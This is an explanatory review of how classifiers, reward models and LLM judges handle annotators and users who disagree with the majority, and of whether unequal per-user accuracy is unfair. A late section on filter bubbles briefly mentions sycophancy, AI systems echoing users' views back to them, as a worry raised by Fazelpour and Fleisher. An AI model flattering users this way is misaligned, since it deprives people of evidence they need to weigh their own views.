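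| | Majority votes | Annotator splits | Annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Share of outputs on disputed posts that matched a dissenter | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. Muhumuza and colleagues state that roughly 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority for all three classifiers, but the same table gives an accuracy of only 55% to 58%. The 70% seems to be the share of outputs that did not match a dissenter, including those that matched none of the three annotators. For the classifier with heads, about 55% of outputs matched the majority, 31% matched a dissenter and 15% matched no annotator.

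If every disputed post split two to one, the classifier trained on majority votes matched about 48% of individual labels on these posts, and the classifier with a separate head for each of the 106 people matched 47%. Modelling people separately therefore did not improve the match once the system had merged their predictions.

Averaging the heads' predictions restores the majority view. If seven heads give a post a 90% chance of being hateful and three give it 10%, the average is 66%, and the system labels the post hateful for all ten people. The other three heads may predict their annotators' judgements correctly, but nobody receives those predictions. Taking a majority vote of the heads, as Davani and colleagues did, would have the same result. To personalise the output, the system would have to give each person the prediction from the head that models their judgement.

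The drop in accuracy on disputed posts doesn't prove that the heads learned badly either. Only three people labelled each post, and their majority may differ from the view of the 106 annotators as a whole. Where it does, even the average of 106 perfect heads would not match the test label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide minority predictions. They suggest jury learning, but HateXplain lacks the demographic information about annotators that this method needs.

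Their evidence on why annotators disagreed is more useful for choosing a design. In 43% of the disputed test posts, nobody chose "normal", and annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive". HateXplain also records which words annotators highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of the cases where two annotators disagreed on one of these posts, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Many annotators therefore seem to have noticed the same words but drawn the line between "offensive" and "hateful" in different places. A personal threshold could capture that kind of disagreement and would take fewer labels to learn than a full head.

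### Clusters of annotators who agree

Clustering annotators could help those who have given too few labels to train a separate head. Belay and colleagues tested this on sentiment, emotion and hate speech data, mostly in African languages. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 annotators had labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676. They formed three clusters and trained one head for each. With one version of the method, the F1 score rose from 50.0 for individual annotators to 71.8 for clusters.

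Belay and colleagues compared clusters with individual annotators in only 15 of the study's 40 datasets, and clusters outperformed individual heads in 11 of them. In many of the other datasets, the same three people had labelled every item, so each annotator already counted as a cluster.

However, the researchers combined the clusters' outputs by majority vote and scored the result against the annotators' majority label. Their results show that clustering can help predict the majority label, but not whether it serves dissenters. To test that, they would have to compare each annotator's labels with the output of that person's own cluster. The predictions would probably still be poor for someone who agrees with nobody, because k-means places every annotator in some cluster.

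### Fifteen algorithms on 46 datasets

Lowmanstone and colleagues did compare predictions with individual labels, and on a much larger scale. Their 46 English datasets covered subjects such as toxicity, politeness, humour and emotion. The 15 algorithms included networks with one head per annotator, recommender-system methods that find people with similar ratings, and a large model for filling gaps in tables. None of them used demographics. The researchers fitted this regression:

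error = α + 0.025 × disagreement + 0.001 × missing labels + γ × test labels + remainder

The error is the average squared difference between an annotator's actual and predicted ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range. The term α has a separate value for each combination of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset whose ratings the same algorithm predicted. Disagreement is the average share of other annotators who rated a text differently from the annotator. The missing-labels term measures how many texts the annotator did not rate, and the test-labels term uses a logarithm to adjust for how many of the annotator's ratings were in the test set. These last three terms are in standard deviations from the dataset's average.

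An annotator whose disagreement was one standard deviation above average had 0.025 more error, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.033. If an algorithm predicts "toxic" or "non-toxic", each wrong answer has a squared error of 1, so 0.025 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The gap between people one standard deviation above and below the average would be five points. The result did not depend on any one family of algorithms, and it held when the researchers repeatedly resampled the collections the datasets came from.

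Giving fewer labels had no significant effect (estimate 0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003), so any harm from it was probably much smaller than the harm from disagreeing. This is surprising, because Balayn blamed poor predictions partly on a lack of data, as did Davani and colleagues. But the study is correlational, and people who label many texts may differ in other ways from those who label few. A direct test would be to remove some of a person's labels, retrain the algorithm and measure how much worse its predictions for that person became.

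The disagreement score also does not separate dissent from carelessness, because careless labels raise an annotator's score and are harder to predict. Measuring disagreement on training labels and error on test labels does not solve this, because a careless annotator is likely to be careless in both. Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the datasets' creators to ensure that labels reflected what annotators really thought.

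The pooled estimate of 0.025 doesn't show how much personalisation helped, either. Three of the 15 algorithms are plain averages, and one of these predicts the average rating of a text for everyone, so it is bound to do worse for dissenters. Leaving out the averages did not materially change the result, so the problem also affects algorithms that model individuals. To find out whether these algorithms reduced the penalty for dissent, a tester would have to compare the slope for a shared output with the slope for a personalised one on the same annotators.

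### Reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with reward models. For these models, per-user accuracy is the share of a person's choices between two answers that the model predicts correctly. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured it for users with common and uncommon preferences in two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority was defined as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. In DSP, each user was assigned one of five types of preference, three of which were minority types held by 5% of users each.

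| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all users | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

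VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are all personalised, but only P-RLHF, which learns a set of numbers to represent each user, greatly improved accuracy for minorities. In DSP, it reduced the gap from 47 percentage points to 9 while barely lowering accuracy for the majority. In Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO were even less accurate for minority users than the shared model was. Being able to give users different outputs is therefore not enough to close the gap. Zhao and colleagues argue that common preferences still dominate training because their examples are more numerous and more consistent.

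PAFO, their own method, starts with a model trained on everyone and trains a separate copy further on each minority group. In Personal-LLM, this specialist reached 86.7% accuracy for the minority but only 74.5% for the majority. PAFO then trains a single model to reproduce, for each user, how strongly the model for that user's group preferred one answer to the other. Developers need to know the groups only during training, because the final model identifies users by a learned representation and their past choices. The final model was more accurate than P-RLHF for both minority and majority users in both datasets, so it did not make performance more equal by lowering accuracy for the majority.

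These are the clearest cases of personalisation narrowing the gap, but the researchers had adapted both datasets to create the imbalance. Assigned preference types are probably easier to learn than real people's opinions, which can be inconsistent or depend on the question. The shared model was 31.5% accurate for minorities in DSP, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that their preferences often opposed the majority's. Learning such consistent opposition can greatly improve a model's accuracy.

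Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for the same benefit in data from real people and did not find it. They gave each user a set of weights made up of a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

Setting every user's deviation to zero leaves only the shared part of the model, so the change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes. For 200 users in Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between answers, the full model was about 67% accurate, compared with 64% for the starting reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the shared part.

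There was no gain even for users with at least 200 choices each. For new users, using five choices to learn a personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared weights alone. Eldagla and colleagues also found no benefit on PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries.

A method that cannot detect personal preferences would give the same null result, so the researchers tested theirs on artificial users with known preferences. For these users, weights learned from a user's own choices were 40 percentage points more accurate than weights learned from another user's. In the real data, the difference was about zero. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so there was enough data per person to learn a strong preference. Real people may still differ in weaker or more complicated ways that the method misses.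 The average change could also be near zero because gains for dissenters offset losses for others.

*P-GenRM* (2026), which describes a personalised reward model, reports more equal results in PRISM. It groups users into clusters of very different sizes. Accuracy was 65.3% over all choices and 65.2% when every cluster counted equally, so the model was about as accurate for small clusters as for large ones. The standard deviation across clusters was four percentage points. However, cluster averages can hide users whom the model serves badly, and personalisation may not be the reason the results were even. *PEBS* (2026) reports an accuracy of 64.0% for a single shared model on 278 PRISM users whose choices were not in its training data. This is close to the accuracy of the personalised model, so personalisation may have added little in PRISM, although the two tests used different data and the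 figures are not directly comparable.

### Language models as judges and safety classifiers

Developers also use language models as judges that rate other models' answers in place of people. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with 36 human raters. The researchers calculated how closely each person's ratings followed the average of everyone else's. The judge followed the group average more closely than 29 of the 36 people did, and about as well as a panel of two human raters.

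That makes the judge a good substitute for the average rater, but not necessarily for each individual. A judge that followed the average perfectly would suit people near it but fail those far from it, as a classifier that returns the majority vote does. A panel of several models would probably not solve this, because averaging more models brought only modest gains, whereas adding human raters helped substantially. The researchers suggest that language models may be less independent of each other than people are.

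How closely a judge's ratings match a person's also depends on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five language models with three people who rated the same answers to questions about culture. For ratings of how well an answer did its task, the average correlation between a model and a person was 0.42, or 88% of the correlation between two people. On two more subjective criteria, it was 0.21 and 0.24, or 58% and 66% of the correlation between two people. Three raters are too few to show whether the models matched people with unusual opinions less closely than others.

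*PluriHarms* (2026) tests safety models, which judge whether a request to an AI system is harmful, by comparing their predictions with each annotator's harm ratings and with the average rating. One approach gives GPT-4.1 examples of a person's past ratings. Another has GPT-4.1 summarise the person's values from those ratings and then use the summary to predict new ones. Past ratings are likely to be more informative than demographics, since Wang and colleagues found that adding traits to prompts barely improved predictions of individual judgements.

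Adapting the models to average ratings helped little. GPT-4.1 predicted no better after seeing average ratings than without any examples, possibly because it already reflected common opinion. Using a safety classifier's estimated probability of harm worked better than using its yes-or-no answer. But that probability is the same for every user, so it can't be used to tell which users would consider a request harmful. A developer who wants to serve users who disagree with the majority needs some ratings from those users.

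## Whether unequal accuracy is unfair

A single-output classifier can rarely avoid serving dissenters worse than other users, and even personalised classifiers tend to do so. Measuring this gap doesn't settle whether it is unfair to anyone. In 2019, Balayn and colleagues argued briefly that ignoring some people's opinions more than others' makes those people's experience of the system "less valued", and that users can perceive this as unfair. But people sometimes perceive unfairness where there is none, so the argument needs more steps.

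### The argument from equal claims

A fuller version has four premises:

1. Everyone who uses a service has an equal claim to have it work for them.
2. On a subjective task, careful people can disagree without any of them being mistaken.
3. A classifier that keeps overriding the same people's judgements works worse for them than for others.
4. The operator has no reason for this that those people could reasonably accept, because their judgements are not mistakes.

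If all four are true, the classifier treats those people unfairly.

The classifier overrides the same people each time, and this matters. Readers who lose to the majority only now and then have a reason to accept the arrangement, since the same rule benefits them about as often as it benefits anyone else. That reason doesn't apply to Chloe, who got the wrong output on three of the five comments while Ana always got the right one.

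Chloe could complain that the classifier's 40% accuracy for her is lower than its 100% for Ana, or that 40% is too low whatever Ana's figure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between what a person is due in comparison with others and what they are due regardless of others. Dispersion reflects only the comparative complaint. If the forum cut Ana's accuracy to 40%, Chloe would lose that complaint but could still object that 40% is too low.

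To be unfair, low accuracy must also affect the user's experience. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On a forum where the classifier only suggests comments for human moderators to check, a reader for whom it is 40% accurate might see much the same discussion as everyone else. Missing a death threat also lowers accuracy no more than missing a mild jibe, although it could do far more harm. A forum's operators would therefore need to find out how the errors affect users before they could say how serious the unfairness is.

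### Equality without benefit

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to treating equality as the only goal. They argue that researchers have adopted "strict egalitarianism by default" because the usual measures record only the gaps between groups, not how well off each group is. A developer can then satisfy the measure by levelling down, which means making the better-off groups worse off. Performance dropped when they enforced equality with two common toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Balayn and colleagues were adding their own measure to the IBM toolkit in 2019.

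The philosophical objection to levelling down is older than machine learning. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat an example in which a lifeboat carrying three people will sink unless one goes overboard. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive. Many philosophers reject this because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

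Lowering one group's accuracy is levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense only if it does nothing to help the worse-off group. The coin tosses are an example, since they lowered Ana's accuracy without raising Ben's or Chloe's. Settling half of the disputed comments in a minority's favour is not levelling down, because the minority benefits from the majority's loss.

The best reply to the objection is to replace equality with priority for the people whom the classifier serves worst. This view, called prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, so it provides no reason to make Ana worse off. But the extra weight may need to be large. If four fifths of readers want a comment hidden and one fifth want to see it, showing it satisfies one reader for every four it disappoints. A forum should show it only if it values a correct output for one minority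 reader more than correct outputs for four majority readers. A sufficientarian, who wants everyone to reach an adequate level, would instead ask whether the classifier is already accurate enough for the minority.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose something close to the sufficientarian view. Their "minimum rate constraints" require every group to reach a chosen level on a measure such as the true positive rate, and developers improve performance for the groups that fall short without reducing it for the others. This works well when one group's gain doesn't harm another, as when a personalised filter improves for Chloe and stays the same for Ana. But when both sides share one output, raising one side's accuracy above a certain point must lower the other's.

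The premise about equal claims therefore needs amending. Users whom a classifier serves badly have a strong claim to better service, but how strong depends on how much the improvement would harm other people. A gap in accuracy that nobody could narrow without greatly harming others may be regrettable but not unfair.

Levelling down can also express an attitude towards the group that was worse off. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld a decision by the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The closure was equal in that neither Black nor white residents could use the pools, but it expressed the same contempt as the segregation. If a forum responded to a minority's complaints by switching off its filter for everyone, it might suggest, much more mildly, that the other users would rather lose the filter than share it. Yet the same act can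 express solidarity. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, and Mittelstadt and colleagues report that gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. A forum's decision to pause its filter while it collected better labels would be more like Benton County's decision than Jackson's.

### Unequal errors that wrong nobody

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, questions whether unequal error rates are unfair at all. He imagines giving each person a random coin and then sending them at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5. The table assumes that the share of coins landing heads exactly matches the chances on their labels.

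| Room | Coins | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 with a 0.75 chance of heads, 8 with 0.125 | 3 + 1 = 4 of 20 |
| B | 10 with a 0.6 chance of heads, 10 with 0.4 | 4 + 4 = 8 of 20 |

The program is wrong twice as often for people in room B. But it ignores which room they are in, it uses the only relevant information, and no other program could be expected to do better. Hedden concludes that the program is perfectly fair and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness but never amount to it. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, his example rules out all but calibration within groups, which requires a score of 0.7, for instance, to mean a 70% chance for the members of every group.

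Some of the inequality in a toxicity classifier's accuracy across users comes from users' own labelling mistakes. A personalised classifier could know every reader's settled opinion and still have unequal measured accuracy. If one reader always labels comments according to that opinion and another mislabels a fifth of them by mistake, its measured accuracy is 100% for the first reader and 80% for the second. The second reader has no grounds for complaint, because the classifier predicted their settled opinion correctly every time.

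The program makes more mistakes in room B because nobody can predict how those coins will land, but errors on consistent dissenters have a different cause. A dissenter's judgement may be perfectly predictable, and the classifier contradicts it anyway because most other people want a different output. Another output would have been right for the dissenter, so the error reflects a decision about whom to serve. Unlike errors due to chance, that decision needs a justification, though it may have a good one.

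A shared classifier can even fail calibration within groups, the criterion that Hedden keeps. If everyone in a group of 80 readers finds a comment toxic and the other 20 readers do not, a classifier trained on all 100 judgments gives the comment a score of 0.8. That score correctly estimates the share of readers who object, but it is wrong as a prediction about a reader from either group, since the real chance is 100% in one and 0% in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an objection by Lily Hu that only a perfectly accurate algorithm could be calibrated for every possible group, so someone still has to decide which groups matter.

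Other philosophers think Hedden's example leaves out what makes unequal errors unfair. Lazar and Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), accept that the coin program is not unfair, because nothing is at stake and the rooms have no history of injustice. They propose that a model is just only if developers cannot improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing it for advantaged ones. They think poor performance is worse when it is avoidable, when it results from past injustice, and when the organisation behind the model is powerful.

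This principle protects fewer people than Balayn's definition does. Someone who dislikes sarcasm more than most readers do is a dissenter, but society has not systematically disadvantaged such people. Lowmanstone and colleagues ask whether modelling unusual annotators poorly is disparate impact, a legal term for a rule that applies to everyone but burdens one group more. The term normally covers groups with a protected attribute, not everyone who holds an unpopular opinion. On Lazar and Stone's view, unequal accuracy is most worrying when an opinion group overlaps with a disadvantaged one, and a forum can find this out only by comparing both kinds of group.

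People without a theory of fairness also seem to care about causes. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was 88% accurate and a model trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems, which were 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often judged it fairer to preserve the difference. They accepted a gap more readily if they thought cancer was harder to detect in one group than if they blamed unbalanced data.

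The participants came mainly from university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data-science groups, so other people might answer differently. Their answers also cannot show what is fair, and it is odd to prefer accuracy of 88% for some users and 78% for others to 88% for everyone. But it is useful to distinguish the causes of a gap, because one caused by a reader's inconsistency needs a different response from one caused by the developer discarding that reader's labels.

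### Whether both sides can be right

The argument for unfairness also relies on the idea that neither side of a subjective dispute is mistaken. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, which he presented to the Aristotelian Society in 2003, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which a person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. His example is a dispute about whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso. Most people find such cases easy to imagine, but a short proof seems to rule them out. Applied to a comment, it runs as follows:

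1. Ana believes that the comment is toxic, and Chloe believes that it is not.
2. If the comment is toxic, Chloe believes something untrue.
3. If the comment is not toxic, Ana believes something untrue.
4. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
5. Therefore one of them has made a mistake.

Realists accept the proof. Some add that Ana and Chloe may both have considered the comment properly, so neither made a mistake she should have avoided, even though one of them is wrong. Kölbel finds this puzzling because it means flawless reasoning can lead to a false belief. Another response is that the two women don't contradict each other. Ana means that the comment offends Ana, Chloe means that it doesn't offend Chloe, and both are right. Kölbel defends a third view, a form of relativism in which the disagreement is both real and faultless.

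Philosophers have not settled whether two people can disagree without either being wrong. *In Search of Faultless Disagreement* (Zouhar 2014) examines three definitions of disagreement and concludes that it is hard to find one that leaves both sides correct. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) locates the conflict in preferences instead of beliefs, so two people who want different things can be at odds without either believing anything false.

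The case against unequal accuracy does not depend on whether there is a fact about which comments are toxic. Ratings of the Wikipedia comments describe each reader's own reaction, so opposite ratings can both be true. Even if there were such a fact, an operator would need some way to discover it before dismissing Chloe's judgement as a mistake.

A realist could answer that the majority vote is a way of discovering what is toxic. But that method relies on readers making independent errors, and readers who share a culture or a political outlook may all make the same error. The operator would first have to show that the majority judges toxicity reliably, which is difficult without an independent standard.

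Some people are mistaken even about subjective matters. Kölbel gives the example of a man who thinks one film star is prettier than another because he has forgotten what the second looked like. Similarly, an annotator who labels a coded insult harmless because they don't know what it means has missed a fact, and might change the label after learning it.

### Bigots, targets and bystanders

A correct judgement can still give other people little reason to go along with it. Someone who enjoys racist jokes may correctly report that a slur would not drive him away from a forum. But if he says the slur should stay, he is saying that the people it insults should put up with it, and his indifference gives them no reason to.

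Per-user accuracy doesn't account for why a user disagrees with the majority. Suppose ten readers each dissent from the majority on 10 of 100 comments. Five of them recognise coded insults against their own religion that everyone else misses. The other five see nothing wrong with slurs that everyone else wants removed. A classifier that returns the majority vote is 90% accurate for all ten, so they would belong to the same ADR group. A developer trying to improve that group's accuracy would have as much reason to stop flagging the slurs as to start flagging the coded insults.

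Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that people are neither equally informed nor equally affected by a model's decisions. They also warn against confusing statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose label is far from the average is statistically biased. But if that annotator belongs to the group a comment attacks and knows more about the context, the average label may reflect the other annotators' prejudice.

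In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) agree that not every minority position deserves to be preserved. They draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people who have lived under a form of oppression, and have worked with others to understand and resist it, often recognise it better than outsiders do. A Black woman with this experience might notice that an apparently flattering phrase is a harmful stereotype. The theory does not attribute this ability to every member of a group. Forum operators who simply hired more annotators from a targeted group could therefore wrongly believe that they had included this insight. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, advocacy groups and other people who have studied the problem.

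They also suggest asking annotators for their reasons. In the example of the ten readers, a developer could check the explanation "this number is a code for a neo-Nazi slogan" for a label of "toxic", but would have much less to check in "It's only a joke". Reasons would take longer to collect than labels, but they could separate two sets of dissenters whom the ADR groups together.

Giving some judgements more weight is open to abuse. Gupta and colleagues, whose classifier prioritised annotators from the group a comment targeted, warn that a developer could use the same method to favour people who are already privileged. An operator could also call any inconvenient opinion bigoted. Operators would limit such abuse by stating in advance which judgements will not count, and by basing that rule on harm to others instead of unpopularity. The forum could still report its classifier's accuracy for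 the people it had decided not to accommodate, so that others could question the decision.

The argument that unequal accuracy is unfair has to distinguish between whether a reader's opinion of a comment is mistaken and whether the reader has a claim to a classifier that matches it. That claim also depends on how matching the reader's opinion would affect everyone else.

### Choosing one rule for everyone

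When a forum deletes a comment, it deletes it for all its readers, so it needs a single rule however much they disagree. People who lose a decision may still have good reason to accept it if the group reached it fairly. Citizens who voted for the losing party, for example, don't usually conclude that they were wronged. If a forum's members had an equal say in its rules, the operator could give dissenters a reason to accept a rule without calling their judgement mistaken.

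Binns and colleagues argue that "there can be no formula" for how far a classifier must reflect different viewpoints to be fair. They describe several ways in which online communities choose the people who enforce their norms. Reddit moderators may appoint themselves, Wikipedia uses partly democratic procedures, and the question-and-answer network StackExchange grants powers to users who have earned good reputations. Some communities may legitimately want a homogeneous "safe space" with unusual rules. Others may want as wide a range of participants as possible, but they still have to decide which errors to reduce. A forum should flag fewer comments if an underrepresented group is leaving because moderators delete too much, and more if the group is leaving because of abuse.

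A support group for abuse survivors could decide, after proper discussion, to remove all jokes about violence. A member who finds such jokes harmless would then get less accurate outputs than the others, but it is hard to see how the group would have wronged them. This is a serious objection to requiring equal accuracy in public moderation.

But the objection applies only where a fair procedure exists, and majority votes on training labels are not elections. The annotators are usually paid strangers who will never use the forum, and nobody tells them that they are setting its rules. The forum's members may not know that the vote took place. Even a real vote is harder to justify to people who lose every time, which is why democracies commonly protect some minority interests from majority decisions.

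Fazelpour and Fleisher offer a way to assess the development process itself. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified suppression of relevant disagreement during development, and they argue that developers should look for it at each stage instead of waiting for bad results. One reason is that the team that builds a dataset often can't control the classifiers that other organisations later train on it, but it can control whether it keeps the individual labels. They also think open disagreement is valuable in its own right, because it forces people to state and defend their assumptions.

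A fair decision can also become outdated. Binns and colleagues note that a classifier trained on past judgements restricts future speech according to what people used to find acceptable, while in a healthy public sphere people change their minds. Members who agreed to a rule five years ago may no longer support it, and newcomers never agreed to it. Measuring accuracy for each user from time to time would show which users the rule keeps disadvantaging, and so when the forum should reopen the discussion.

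Dissenters who dislike a forum's rules can usually go elsewhere, which gives them another reason to tolerate the rules, but only if other forums don't make the same mistakes. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that an arbitrary decision by one lender may be harmless, but becomes a moral problem when all lenders use the same algorithm and one person can't borrow anywhere. Toxicity classifiers could have a similar effect if many forums use the same one. Binns and colleagues mention that by 2017 the *New York Times* was moderating comments with Google's Perspective, a service that grew partly out of the project behind the Wikipedia data.

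### Filter bubbles from shared and personal filters

Balayn and colleagues also argue that constantly ignoring minority opinions endangers society by reinforcing filter bubbles, in which people encounter only views like their own. They cite earlier work on filter bubbles but present no evidence that toxicity classifiers contribute to them.

A shared classifier shows everyone the same comments, so it is not obvious how it would create a bubble. It would most likely do so by causing people to leave. Binns and colleagues suggest that online polarisation will probably increase if people with certain viewpoints feel unwelcome. Dissenters might leave a forum whose filter doesn't reflect their judgement and gather in one that suits them better, and both forums would then contain less disagreement.

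Testing the filter-bubble argument would require showing that people with low per-user accuracy leave more often than others who are equally active, that the classifier causes them to leave, and that they then read a narrower range of opinions. The second step is the hardest to show, because people who disagree with most of a forum's members may leave regardless of its filter. An experiment could randomly give some readers the shared filter and others a personalised one, then compare how many stay, what they read, and how they regard their opponents. Without such evidence, the filter-bubble argument adds little to the argument from equal claims.

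Personalised filters may carry a greater risk of isolating users from opposing views. Balayn and colleagues give the example of a comment that Israeli policies are killing Arab children. Annotators split evenly over whether it was toxic. A perfectly accurate personal filter would hide it from the half who found it toxic. If those readers mostly disagreed with its politics, each side would no longer see the other's strongest accusations. Accuracy would still be 100% for every user, so dispersion would be zero.

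The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this splitting of information as a fairness concern about personalisation in general. Fazelpour and Fleisher raise a related worry about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to repeat a user's views back to them. They regard disagreement as evidence about how confident a person should be. Someone who learns that half of careful readers consider a comment acceptable has a reason to reconsider, which they lose if a filter silently removes the comment.

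The problem arises partly because the labels record what readers find toxic rather than what they want hidden. A reader can find a comment toxic and still want to know that somebody wrote it. A forum could ask readers separately what offends them and what they want hidden. It could also hide a disputed comment behind a notice such as "about half of readers find this offensive" and let each reader decide whether to open it. That would protect readers from unwanted insults while still showing them that other people judge the comment differently.

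However, Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that forums give competing views equal space only when they are equally well justified. When there is a justified consensus, they recommend giving views space in proportion to their support. Giving fringe opinions equal space to prevent isolation would make them look more common than they are.

### A private filter, a public removal and a medical label

The strength of the argument depends on what the output does.

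| Use | Does serving one person cost others? | Can a judgement be mistaken? | Who can suffer from unequal treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private comment filter | Rarely | Hardly, if it concerns the person's own reaction | Readers |
| Public removal of comments | Yes, whenever people disagree | Sometimes, for example about what a coded insult means | Readers, writers and targets |
| Detection of a disease | No | Yes | Patients |

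The argument that unequal accuracy is unfair is strongest for a private filter, which can hide a comment from a child and show it to an adult without either result affecting the other person. The filter exists to apply each reader's judgement, so readers whose judgement it repeatedly fails to apply aren't getting the service they were promised. The operator can't defend the inequality by citing the need for a common rule, and improving the filter for dissenters need not make it worse for anyone else. Improving it may cost money or require more personal data than readers want to give. These are reasons to accept some inequality, but they weaken as better methods become cheaper.

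Equal accuracy would not make up for a filter that isolated its users. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) makes a similar point about policing, arguing that a system that predicts crime and one that relies on cameras would differ morally even if their false positive rates were equal. Fairness depends on how a system works and what it does to people, as well as on how often it errs.

Public removal is harder to judge because readers who disagree cannot all get their way, the writer loses an audience, and the people a comment attacks have more at stake than those who only see it. A forum that removes a threat against a religious minority may become less accurate for readers who thought the threat was funny, but it should still remove it. Low accuracy for the same people should still prompt the forum to ask whether they had a say in the rule, whether they know something the majority doesn't,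 and whether a different rule would help them with few drawbacks. If the forum has good answers, the inequality may be fair.

The premise that neither side is mistaken usually fails for medical labels, because a patient either has cancer or does not, whatever the doctors who label the scan believe. An accurate classifier will, and should, disagree more often with a doctor who misses more tumours, so matching every doctor equally well would be a pointless goal. The inequality that matters is between patients, and it is especially harmful to reduce it by lowering accuracy for the better-served group. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of cancers in men and 80% in women, and there are 1,000 cancers in each group. Lowering the rate for men to 80% would remove the gap by missing another 100 cancers in men, without finding any more in women.

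Disagreement between doctors is still worth recording. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) cites work by Cheplygina and Pluim in which disagreement about medical images was useful for classifying them. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that researchers are wrong to take disagreement seriously only on subjective tasks. On a difficult factual question, one expert may notice something the others miss, and a majority vote would discard that expert's label. The label is worth keeping because it may be correct, not because the expert is entitled to a classifier that agrees with them.

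Deciding what to do about a diagnosis is more subjective than making one. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that mammography screening can lead to unnecessary treatment, including surgery, while rabies is so dangerous that doctors should treat a suspected case even after a negative diagnosis. Two patients who accept the same estimate of a 3% chance of cancer could reasonably choose differently, one having a biopsy and the other waiting. A system that recommended whatever most patients prefer would repeatedly be wrong for the same cautious people. They would have much the same complaint as a reader whose private filter fits badly, and the hospital could address it by giving each patient the estimate and letting them choose.
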